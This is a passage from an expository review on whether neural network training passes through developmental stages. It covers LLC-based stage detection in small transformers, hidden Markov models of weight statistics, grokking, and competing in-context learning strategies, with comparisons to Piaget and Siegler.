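where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor.) Suppose that a network has only two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². Both weights matter, and λ is 1, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume a hundred times smaller. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can vary freely and λ is ½. The volume then becomes only ten times smaller. Because weights that make no difference lower the LLC, researchers can also read it as a measure of how complex the network is.

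Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, a program takes many small random steps through nearby settings of the weights. It also has a tendency to move towards lower loss and back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the checkpoint)

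where nβ is a constant, about 21.7 with the settings they used for language models. If the average loss along the way is 0.5 higher than at the checkpoint, the estimate is about 11. When the weights can vary freely in many directions, random steps do less damage, so the estimate is lower. For their main language model, they took 20 random walks of 200 steps from each checkpoint.

The definition requires a local minimum, but most checkpoints are not at one. The estimates were still stable as long as the pull back towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but why the method works at such checkpoints is an open problem.

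The reason for looking at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. Bayesian inference compares regions of possible weights by a score that is approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples and a lower score is better. Suppose that one region has a loss of 1.00 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.95 and an LLC of 30. The simpler region wins until there are about 3,200 examples, after which the more accurate one does. More data can therefore cause a sudden switch to a more complex solution.

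Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. They expected the LLC to level off briefly while a network stayed close to one solution, and to change as the network moved to another. They therefore treated the plateaus as boundaries and called each period of change between two plateaus a stage. This is nearly the reverse of the traditional staircase, where the flat parts are the stages.

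They located the plateaus by fitting a smooth curve to the noisy estimates and calculating its slope against the logarithm of training time, so that steps 1,000 to 2,000 count as much as steps 10,000 to 20,000. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is below a chosen threshold. The result depends on how often they saved checkpoints, how much they smoothed the curve, whether they used the logarithm, and the threshold. With these choices fixed, a program could find the boundaries without further human judgement.

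### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer transformer with about 3.4 million weights and eight attention heads per layer. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text, saving a checkpoint every 10 steps. They used the LLC to divide training into five stages, then searched for changes in what the model could do and how it worked.

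| Stage | Steps | What developed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Using the positions of tokens; completing common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

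At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were closest to those of a table of how often each token follows each other token. Removing all information about position barely changed the loss before that point but made the predictions worse afterwards, which suggests that the model had begun to use word order. During LM2, the model also got better at completing words like "Linux" and "Python", which its small vocabulary splits into several tokens.

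The induction mechanism formed over three stages. In LM2, the heads that would later form it began to write and read information in the same part of the tokens' lists of numbers, before induction was measurable in the model's answers or in these heads' attention patterns. McClelland's balance-scale network had a similar hidden period, when its connections for distance were developing but it still answered by weight alone. In LM3, two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token. This tendency strengthened further in LM4, when two second-layer heads became induction heads.

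This order is the reverse of the one in Muşat and colleagues' proof, where the second layer develops before the first, but the results don't necessarily conflict because the two studies measured different things. Muşat and colleagues tracked the weights, while Hoogland and colleagues tested which tokens the heads attended to, and a second-layer head can hardly pass a test of induction before the first layer supplies the information it needs. In real text, attending to the previous token also helps a model in other ways, such as completing common phrases.

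LM4 also came earlier in training than the period in which Olsson and colleagues' models formed induction heads. Each training step used about 100,000 tokens, so LM4 ran from roughly 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. Piaget likewise allowed the ages of his stages to vary but held that their order was fixed.

Stage numbers do not correspond across models. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which finished learning simple pairs of tokens and began to use position at step 900, just as the two-layer model did. But the one-layer model's LLC had an additional plateau at about step 400, so this change came at its second stage boundary rather than at the first, as in the two-layer model.

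Hoogland and colleagues also found five stages in a different kind of transformer. This one, with about 50,000 weights, had to infer a hidden linear rule from up to eight noisy examples. In its first 1,000 steps it learned to give the best answer possible without using the examples, which is close to zero. By step 40,000 it could use the examples to infer the rule. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Meanwhile the LLC fell and many weights shrank to zero, so the network may have been getting simpler. They found no significant change in the last stage, which ended at step 500,000. Standard measures of the loss's curvature around the current weights revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages.

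Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that all transformers go through these stages, or that they found every interesting change. They suspect that the small vocabulary made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, because each pair of tokens is more common when there are fewer tokens. They could not fully explain why the LLC falls in LM3, when the model is gaining an ability. The word "drives" in their title goes further than their evidence, which shows that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the model. They left the question of whether one causes the other to future work.

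### Hidden states inferred from the weights

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, including their average, spread and overall size, rather than a single number like the LLC. They rescaled each statistic to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that statistics with large values would not dominate.

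Hu and colleagues then fitted a hidden Markov model to these numbers. In this kind of statistical model, a training run is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical values of the 14 statistics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. They fitted models with different numbers of states to many runs of the same task, then chose among them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra states. The resulting model maps the routes that different runs take from the start of training to the end.

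In one task, a small transformer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so the answer to 100 + 20 is 7. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set things like the starting weights, and mapped the training into six states. Every run began in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Some runs went there directly, while others passed through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2.

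The direct route was the fastest. In runs that took it, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations when they left state 1, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 in slower runs. Hu and colleagues called a state a detour if some runs skipped it and spending time in it was associated with slower learning. Piaget held that children never skip a stage, so a detour would not count as a stage by his standard.

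The proportion of time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how soon the networks learned to solve new problems. Some of this relationship is to be expected, because a network that takes longer will usually spend more time in the states that come before success. The map also doesn't show an important change, the memorisation of the training examples, because it happened entirely within state 1.

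Hu and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to find differences between training runs that the loss did not show. They examined five runs of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The average weight rose and then fell in some runs, and fell and then rose in others, but it ended up nearly the same in all five. It is still unclear what this difference means for the models' abilities.

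But the method also finds states where learning is smooth. When Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks to sort photographs into 100 categories, all 40 went through the same five states in the same order. The weights just grew larger and more spread out from each state to the next, and Hu and colleagues describe this learning as smooth. A hidden Markov model can only represent a training run as a series of separate states, so it divides even a steady increase into states.

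The number of states also depends on what researchers measure. For the addition task, using all 14 statistics gave six states, but using only the overall size of the weights gave 15. A simpler method, which grouped similar checkpoints regardless of their order, used 16 groups, the most that Hu and colleagues allowed.

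## Whether stages of network training meet the criteria

Hu and colleagues found separate states even in networks that learned smoothly, so such states do not show that a training run has stages. The six criteria are a stricter test, and they are easier to apply to networks than to children because researchers can train the same network many times, look inside it, and change it partway through.

### Whether the order repeats

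van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the program grouped the training text into batches. For each size, the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model with five states to statistics of the weights. In 48 of the 50 runs, the network went through the states in a single sequence without going back. The table gives the average training step at which each new state began, leaving out the two exceptions.

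| Weights | Second state | Third state | Fourth state | Fifth state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

Both exceptions were at the largest size. They entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, and later fell back to the first. Their loss also spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly.

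The runs may share this order simply because they all followed the same schedule for the learning rate (the size of each update), which rose until about step 2,000 and then fell until the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the speed at which the models' internal representations changed roughly followed this schedule.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) kept the schedule and sorted the same samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. They compared these orders with a random one. Models with 14 million weights went through the same five states each time but spent different amounts of time in them. The states match partly because Elgaar and Amiri fitted one hidden Markov model to all the runs together.

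The models also ended up with different abilities. On test sentences that depended on phrases like "at least two", the 14-million-weight model judged 62% correctly after random ordering, compared with 36% after sorting by word frequency. Sorting by verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question structure from 42% to 55%. If models can go through the same states and still differ this much in ability, the states are a poor predictor of what a model can do.

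Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, tracked abilities directly. They trained small transformers on sequences of facts such as "kc = f", in which letters stand for the elements of a mathematical group. Adding hours on a clock face works this way: on a clock with five hours, 3 + 4 = 2. The letters change meaning from one sequence to the next, so the network can use only the facts earlier in the same sequence. The main network learned to do the following, in this order:

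1. Put the equals signs and commas in the right places.
2. Keep to letters from the same group, and guess one of the two letters in the question.
3. Copy the answer from an identical earlier fact, and then from a reversed one (using "ck = f" to answer "kc =").
4. Recognise the letter that works like zero, and rule out impossible answers.
5. Solve some problems that require combining several facts.

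Todd and colleagues report the same sequence in other runs, but for those runs they plot only the loss and the accuracy on new problems. The evidence for the order in which the separate abilities appear therefore comes mostly from one network.

### Orders that had to happen

Part of that order is what Brainerd called a measurement sequence, because the network cannot have the complete method before it has the parts. For example, if d works like zero and the question is "dp =", the network makes both d and p more likely and then makes d less likely, which leaves p as the answer.

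Logic doesn't require a network to copy answers before it can rule them out, so that part of the order is a finding. But the training data may explain it. Copying an identical fact solves about 68% of the training problems, so learning to copy could improve the network's accuracy much more than learning any other method.

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, found a way to separate the two kinds of order. They trained small transformers on a game in which potions turn one stone into another. Each round uses eight of 108 possible stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and each potion turns a stone into its neighbor along an edge. In one version, the network has to predict a potion's effect without having seen examples of that potion or its opposite. Without those examples, the cube splits into two halves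 of four stones, and the right answer is always in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone.

Saha and colleagues split the network's accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = P(one of the eight stones) × P(correct half, given one of the eight) × P(correct stone, given the correct half)

The correct stone is always in the correct half, so a network can never choose the correct stone more often than the correct half. An order based on those two scores would be partly guaranteed. But each factor in the formula counts only the cases that succeeded at the previous step, so the factors can improve in any order.

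The networks learned the first factor early, then the third, and finally the second. While the third was improving, they got worse at choosing the correct half. Saha and colleagues traced this to a number attached to each stone, which gives a clue about which stones are neighbours. Every stone has three neighbours, two in its own half. A network that guessed evenly among the three would choose the correct half only a third of the time, which is worse than chance, but whenever it chose the correct half it would also have the right stone.

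When the researchers hid the number on the starting stone during testing, the second factor was ahead of the third instead. The last two stages also came in reverse order in some failed runs on a related task. Only the first stage kept its place throughout. About 7% of the 54 runs on the missing-potion task, which used various seeds and settings, reached the last stage, and the main results come from the runs that reached it soonest.

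### Differences in kind

The algebra network gives clear evidence of a difference in kind, because ruling out answers works on problems where there is nothing to copy. Todd and colleagues also located the copying. They took the output of one attention head at a time from a sequence where copying was possible and inserted it into a sequence where it was not. One head raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08.

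The five states in the Pythia models differ in the size and spread of the weights, but nobody has shown that a model in the third state solves problems by a different method from a model in the second. By this criterion, the states are closer to age groups than to stages.

### Scores and averages

Whether a change looks abrupt depends partly on the scoring method. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in what language models can do are a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

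| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The network improves by about ten points from each row to the next, but a graph of complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

According to Kendiukhov, later studies still found sharp changes when they used continuous scores. In one account, a model performs at chance on a task until its loss on the training text falls below a certain value, and then improves steadily. The improvement starts abruptly, but it could be slow.

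Much of this dispute concerns finished models of different sizes, which is more like comparing children of different ages than following one child. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared models of different sizes and also followed models through training. On some tasks, performance seemed to jump from smaller models to larger ones, but the models learned those tasks gradually during training.

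Averages can hide real jumps. If the loss on 1% of tokens suddenly falls from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.04. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that such breakthroughs happen often. Its method splits each change in the loss into contributions from different directions of weight movement, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, some of the groups corresponded to recognisable new abilities. A method that searches for examples changing together is likely to find some, so it would be useful to check whether new examples of the same kind improve at the same moment.

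The algebra network suddenly learned to copy, but it gradually got better at recognising the zero-like letter and ruling out answers.

### Checkpoints and clocks

Gradual change can also look like a sudden jump when researchers measure too rarely, as Adolph and colleagues showed with infants. The public Pythia checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Lee and colleagues found these too far apart to show how induction heads form, so they trained a new model with 14 million weights and saved it every 100 steps.

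van der Wal and colleagues describe an initial learning phase from about step 1,000 to step 10,000 and a "critical" one from there to step 100,000. But they tested the models' accuracy at steps 3,000 and 13,000 and at no point in between, so those scores cannot place a boundary at 10,000.

The choice of clock matters too. Hoogland and colleagues put stage boundaries where the slope of the LLC was zero or close enough to zero, and they measured the slope against the logarithm of time. If L is the LLC at training step t, the two slopes are related by

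dL/d(ln t) = t × dL/dt

Since t is positive, one slope is exactly zero only when the other is. The peaks and troughs of a given curve therefore come at the same steps on either clock. This is not true of slopes that are merely small. In this invented example, the LLC is rising slowly at two points in training:

| Step | Slope per step | Slope in logarithmic time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 2 |
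| 20,000 | 0.0005 | 10 |

A threshold of 5 in logarithmic time accepts the first point as a boundary and rejects the second. A threshold of 0.001 per step does the opposite. The flattest point of a slow stretch also comes slightly earlier in logarithmic time, because multiplying by t makes later slopes look steeper. So a boundary where the LLC stops rising and starts to fall does not depend on the clock, but a boundary where it only rises more slowly may do. (Smoothing the noisy measurements on a different clock could also change the curve itself.)

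### Whether the parts change together

van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that induction heads and several other kinds of attention head form in Pythia models of every size between 2 and 10 billion tokens of training. Whether that is "about the same time" again depends on the clock. The period covers less than 3% of the training, but it ends five times as late as it begins. Nobody said beforehand how large a gap would count against concurrence.

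The states in the weights match these events poorly. Models of all sizes began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, but the first change of state came, on average, at step 2,000 in one size and step 18,000 in another. van der Wal and colleagues say researchers may need to intervene in training to find out whether the states are related to the attention heads.

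Some parts of a network form well before the behaviour that uses them. van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information such as parts of speech from a model's numerical representation of each token. By step 1,000, the representations contained much more of this information than at the start, although the models could not yet produce coherent text. Kendiukhov warns that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it. The algebra network is a clearer case. Early on, it made both letters in the question more likely, which gave it about 50% accuracy on problems with a zero-like letter. The part that eliminates the wrong letter formed later.

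This hidden progress makes stages harder to date, but it is not necessarily evidence against them. A stage theory could predict that parts build up with no visible effect until the last one is in place, and that several abilities then appear. Recognising the zero-like letter and ruling out impossible answers did improve in parallel. Todd and colleagues suspect this is because both make wrong answers less likely, but they have not shown that the same part of the network is responsible for both.

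The evidence for a shared structure is better for copying. The same head copies from both identical and reversed facts. In groups where the order of the letters matters, a reversed fact can give the wrong answer, but the head usually promotes that answer anyway. Knowing how the network solves one kind of problem therefore helps predict which wrong answers the head will promote on another. However, this structure covers only two closely related abilities.

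### Changing what causes a stage

Saxe and colleagues' linear networks come closest to having an independently measured cause. The strengths of the patterns in the data and the size of the starting weights predict when each step will occur, and researchers can measure both before training begins. Language models have no equivalent so far, but researchers have tried to change the course of the models' training.

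Saha and colleagues froze one layer of the potion network at a chosen point in training and let the rest continue to learn. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage considerably delayed the later stages and sometimes prevented them. Freezing it later made no difference. The later stages therefore depend on those layers continuing to change for some time after the first stage. But this does not explain what causes a stage to begin, just as keeping children out of school would delay their reading without explaining why most of them learn at about six.

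Lee and colleagues derived a prediction from theory first. The influence of one training example on another is the effect on the second example's loss of giving the first slightly more weight in training. Lee and colleagues estimate it by taking small random steps around a checkpoint and measuring how far the two losses rise and fall together. Suppose that a proportion π of these steps land in one solution and the rest in another. The two losses then vary together by an additional

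π × (1 − π) × d₁ × d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the two solutions in the average loss on each example. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 3, this comes to 0.06 when π is 0.99 and to 1.5 when π is 0.5. Influence may therefore peak halfway through a transition, especially for the examples on which the two solutions differ most.

They tested this in their linear network trained on living things by removing the dog example for 100 rounds at different points in training. The removal affected the cat example most when the measured influence of dogs on cats peaked, and the sparrow example most at an earlier point. However, this network's learning curves are smooth, so a peak in influence does not prove that a change is discontinuous.

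In the retrained language model, influence between repeated tokens rose sharply to a peak as induction heads formed. The heads had begun to develop slightly earlier, so the peak came too late to predict their onset.

The most convincing experiment changed the training of a transformer with 3 million parameters. For 500 steps at a time, Lee and colleagues gave four times the usual weight to tokens that an induction head could predict. Without this extra weight, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Adding it in the earliest periods delayed them or prevented them from forming properly. Adding it from step 2,000 to step 2,500 made little difference, and adding it from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Measurements of influence in the unaltered model matched this pattern, with extra examples helping once the losses on such tokens had begun to correlate strongly.

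The same lesson therefore helped or harmed depending on when it came, much as the same balance-scale problems taught Siegler's eight-year-olds but confused some of his five-year-olds. Because all the runs had the same starting weights and data order, the timing of the lesson must have caused the difference. But the experiment used only one small network. Influence is also calculated from losses, so it is not fully independent of the behaviour it is meant to explain. As with the LLC, the theory behind the prediction describes Bayesian learning, not ordinary training.

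### Comparisons with children's language

Kendiukhov's review also compares language models with children learning to talk. It describes a babbling phase, in which a model produces random tokens, followed by phases of acquiring syntax and then meaning, and credits this sequence to a 2022 study by Chang and Bergen. But van der Wal and colleagues describe the same study as finding that models first rely on how common each word is and later make more use of context.

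The comparison would be weak even if the description were accurate. Much of the order is guaranteed, because a network with random weights produces random tokens, and a model can't write coherent, meaningful text without using syntax. No one has specified how suddenly the phases should change or which abilities should arrive together.

The review draws another parallel from models that had already finished training. When researchers asked them to write as children of different ages, their language became much more complex between the simulated ages of one and two. This may show that the models have learned what people write about toddlers, but it isn't evidence of the order in which they learned anything.

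The experiments on seeds, scoring and timing are more informative because they could have produced evidence against stages, and some did. The table lists a verdict on each criterion and an experiment that could change that verdict.

| Criterion | Verdict for networks | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Holds for states of the weights in most runs; less certain for abilities, where some orders are guaranteed and others can reverse | Track each ability separately over many runs, with different schedules for the size of the training steps |
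| Qualitative difference | Met where researchers have identified the mechanism, as with copying; not shown for states of the weights | Test whether models in neighbouring states make different kinds of errors on new problems |
| Abruptness | Met for some abilities and not for others; some apparent jumps come from the scoring or from widely spaced checkpoints | Record the probability of the right answer for each example at closely spaced checkpoints |
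| Concurrence | Weak: states, attention heads and abilities often change at different times | Set the largest acceptable gap in advance, then measure all three in the same runs |
| Organising structure | Some support within a single narrow task | Disable a part that two abilities seem to share, and see whether both fail |
| Independently measured cause | Met in linear networks; influence is a candidate in language models | Predict from early measurements when an ability will appear in new runs, then change the proposed cause and see whether the date moves as predicted |

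## Competing mechanisms inside networks as overlapping waves

A network can acquire a new mechanism without losing the old one. If both remain, the network's reliance on each could rise and fall during training, as children's use of each strategy does in Siegler's model. One of the most closely studied examples is a small transformer that can label handwritten characters in two ways.

### Copying a label or remembering it

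Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on 12,800 handwritten characters, each with 20 images and a fixed label. In each training sequence, the network received two labeled images, then a third image that it had to label. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the third. The network could therefore find the matching image and copy its label, or learn over many sequences which label belongs to which character.

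Both strategies give the right answer in training, so Singh and colleagues tested the checkpoints on other kinds of sequence. In this illustration, the last image shows character P, whose label in training was 24, while character Q had the label 25.

| Test | Sequence before the last image | Answer from copying | Answer from stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | P with 0, Q with 1 | 0 | A guess |
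| Swapped labels | P with 25, Q with 24 | 25 | 24 |
| Right label, wrong image | R with 24, S with 31 | A guess | 24 |
| No help | R with 30, S with 31 | A wrong label | 24 |

The network hardly ever passed the last test, even at the end of training. It had learned to use its stored knowledge only to pick between the labels in the sequence. So the network replaced copying with a hybrid strategy that still depended on the context.

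Copying dominated first. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network showed both strategies, and the share of swapped-label tests on which it gave the copied label fell from its peak through 50% towards zero. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already found that in-context learning can fade after long training. They saw this in transformers of various depths, and also when they replaced the images with data from a language model's token representations.

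### How one strategy can help its rival

The network copies using induction heads in its second layer, which depend on first-layer heads that attend to the previous token. When it uses stored labels instead, the first-layer heads attend to the current token, and the second layer picks the label that training linked to the last image.

Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints to find out how much the strategies share. They replaced each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training, when the network no longer copied. Except at the very beginning of training, the network behaved almost exactly as before, and it still copied at the checkpoints where it had copied originally. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the rest from later ones, the network's behaviour stopped changing. The two strategies therefore share the second layer,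 and the shift between them happens in the first.

This sharing helps explain why copying appears at all. When the researchers changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only copying could work, the network made little progress for a long time. It learned to copy quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. That layer might have helped only because it had already been used for copying, so they also tried second layers from a network trained on sequences where copying never works. Layers taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that run still made copying learnable, but earlier and later ones did not.

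Learning to use stored labels builds a part that copying also needs, so copying develops sooner. But this help depends on timing. When Singh and colleagues waited until a network had fully learned to use stored labels before switching it to ordinary sequences, it never began to copy. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory.

They also wrote a very small mathematical model of it:

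loss = (copying error + μ) × stored-label error + α × |a|² × |d|²

Here a and d are lists of numbers that represent the first-layer parts of two strategies, copying and using stored labels. Both errors also depend on two shared lists, which represent the second layer. The last term penalises keeping both a and d. Because d is eight times as long as a, the model learns it more slowly. If μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves some loss, and the model eventually drops a in favour of d. If μ is zero, whichever strategy develops first can stay.

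This suggested that copying might last if the task no longer put it at a disadvantage. In the original task, copying had to match two different images of the same character. When the two images were identical, copying persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

In Siegler's simulations too, one strategy helps another, since each correct count strengthens the memory that will replace counting. In the transformer, though, the strategy that eventually prevails helps the one that fades.

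### Four algorithms in one output

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) measured the shares of four strategies at once. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. The number of chains ranged from 4 to 2,048 across experiments.

To predict the next symbol, a network can count what has happened so far in the sequence, or work out which training chain the sequence probably came from and use that chain's probabilities. Either method can use single symbols or pairs. Suppose there are only two symbols and two training chains. In chain 1, B follows A 80% of the time and A follows B 90% of the time. In chain 2, these figures are 30% and 50%. After the sequence A B A B A A B A, the four algorithms give these predictions:

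| Algorithm | Calculation | Chance that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Count symbols | 3 of the 8 symbols are B | 38% |
| Count pairs | B followed 3 of the 4 earlier As | 75% |
| Recognise the chain from symbols | The counts fit both chains about equally, so average them | 53% |
| Recognise the chain from pairs | Chain 1 is 97% likely, so mostly use its figure | 78% |

(Park and colleagues' version of pair counting also includes a small correction that matters for short sequences.) They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the network's predictions as an average of the four:

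network's prediction = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A network with a weight of 0.6 on counting pairs and 0.4 on recognising the chain from pairs would give B a probability of 76%. The fit was almost perfect in every setting.

With 64 chains, the network mostly counted symbols at first, then pairs. After about 1,000 training steps, recognising the chain from pairs slowly took over. With 128 chains and a different way of representing position, the network spent a long time recognising chains from single symbols before it used pairs at all, so the order is not fixed. In the 128-chain run, the loss on the training chains fell smoothly throughout these changes.

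Because a weighted average of four algorithms is flexible, a good fit alone might not mean much. But Park and colleagues used weights fitted on familiar chains to correctly predict that the network would get worse at new chains as recognition took over from counting.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits behind the four algorithms and tested an explanation for the competition between them. If a network's output is an average of two circuits, training adjusts each circuit in proportion to its weight in that average. A circuit that gets ahead early therefore learns faster, while the other gets little training, so a small early difference could determine the outcome. With 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random seeds split into two groups. Some soon learned to count pairs, and others had not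 done so after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues then changed how quickly networks learned each circuit. When they slowed the learning of pair counting, networks needed about twice as many chains before pair counting became dominant. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network a label identifying each chain, the number of chains needed rose tenfold. Pair counting replaced symbol counting abruptly, whereas recognition from symbols gave way gradually to recognition from pairs.

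### Accuracy against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the balance between two strategies from their properties. The memorising strategy assumes that each new sequence comes from one of the tasks in training. The generalising strategy assumes only that it comes from the same wider family of tasks. After N training steps, the weight on memorising is

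1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C

ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising than with generalising on the training tasks. C measures how much more complex memorising is:

C = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity, K, by compressing the code and data needed to carry it out. They chose α, β and γ to fit the networks' behaviour.

With invented values of 0.5 for α, 0.1 for γ × ΔL and 10 for C, the weight on memorising is 12% after 6,400 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 88% after 14,400. The simpler strategy comes first, and the more accurate one gains as evidence builds up. Memorising more training tasks takes more information, which raises C. If C doubles to 20, the weight does not reach 50% until step 40,000, four times as late. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the crossover time rose faster than the number of tasks, although their last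 two measurements departed from the predicted curve.

The formula closely fitted behaviour on three kinds of task. It comes closer to an independently measured cause than Park and colleagues' weights do, because researchers can calculate a strategy's loss and complexity without looking at the network. But it is only partly independent, since its three constants are estimated from the behaviour it explains. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that the size of a compressed program may be a poor guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer.

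### Memorising first and generalising later

In grokking, the strategies come in the opposite order. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on the remainder task that Hu and colleagues also used. The model soon memorised the training examples, but needed about 10,000 passes through them to solve nearly all the others.

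Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network ended up with. The network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with trigonometric identities, much as adding hours moves a hand around a clock. It does this at five frequencies. They could measure how well this general method worked at each checkpoint by removing everything except those five frequencies, and could measure the memorised answers by removing only those five.

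The general method improved gradually while the network still failed on new examples. Accuracy on those examples jumped only later, as weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. The network therefore contained both mechanisms for a long time, although its accuracy gave evidence of only one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes memorisation, formation of the general circuit and clean-up as "partially overlapping" phases.

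Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained the general circuit's success by weight decay, which favours circuits that can give confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a general one does not, so there should be a training set size at which the two are equally efficient. When they continued training a grokked network on a much smaller set, it went back to memorising, as they had predicted.

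Varma and colleagues also trained 200 networks on datasets near the critical size. At least six ended with partial accuracy on new examples, and one of these got 83% right. The researchers interpret such results as a mixture of the two circuits, but they also suspect that a network may learn several general circuits one after another. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes more direct evidence of coexistence. Doshi and colleagues found memorisation and generalisation in the same network and could reduce the memorisation by removing particular neurons.

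The competing strategies that Singh and colleagues studied share parts, but *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) reports two competing groups of neurons that were largely separate, in a network that grokked a different task. Networks also do not always memorise first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), small transformers generalised without delay even when they had enough capacity to memorise the data, while larger ones memorised first. The change came at roughly the size at which memorising became faster than generalising.

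Varma and colleagues' explanation is incomplete because grokking can also happen without weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) notes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

### A switch without a visible overlap

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, describe changes that look more like a staircase. They had 99 people and 99 very small networks make a choice based on which way a cloud of dots was moving. Partway through, without announcement, the dots' colour also began to indicate the right answer. Of the 99 people, 57 later said they had used the colour, and 49 improved more suddenly than anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful.

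Some of the networks also improved suddenly, after delays of different lengths, although they learned by small adjustments throughout. Each input passed through a gate, a number that multiplied its effect, and a penalty in training pushed the gates towards zero. A network could therefore learn about colour while a gate near zero kept that knowledge from affecting its answers. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". Siegler's waves include only strategies that a child uses, so these networks would have one strategy before the sudden improvement, even though they had already learned part of another.

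### Where the analogy with children is weaker

Mechanisms in Singh's and Park's networks coexist and gradually shift in dominance, much as strategies do in Siegler's model. But a wave in Siegler's model shows how often a child uses a strategy, while Park and colleagues' weights show how much an algorithm contributes to an average. A child may count on one trial and retrieve the answer on the next, whereas a network may blend strategies in a single output.

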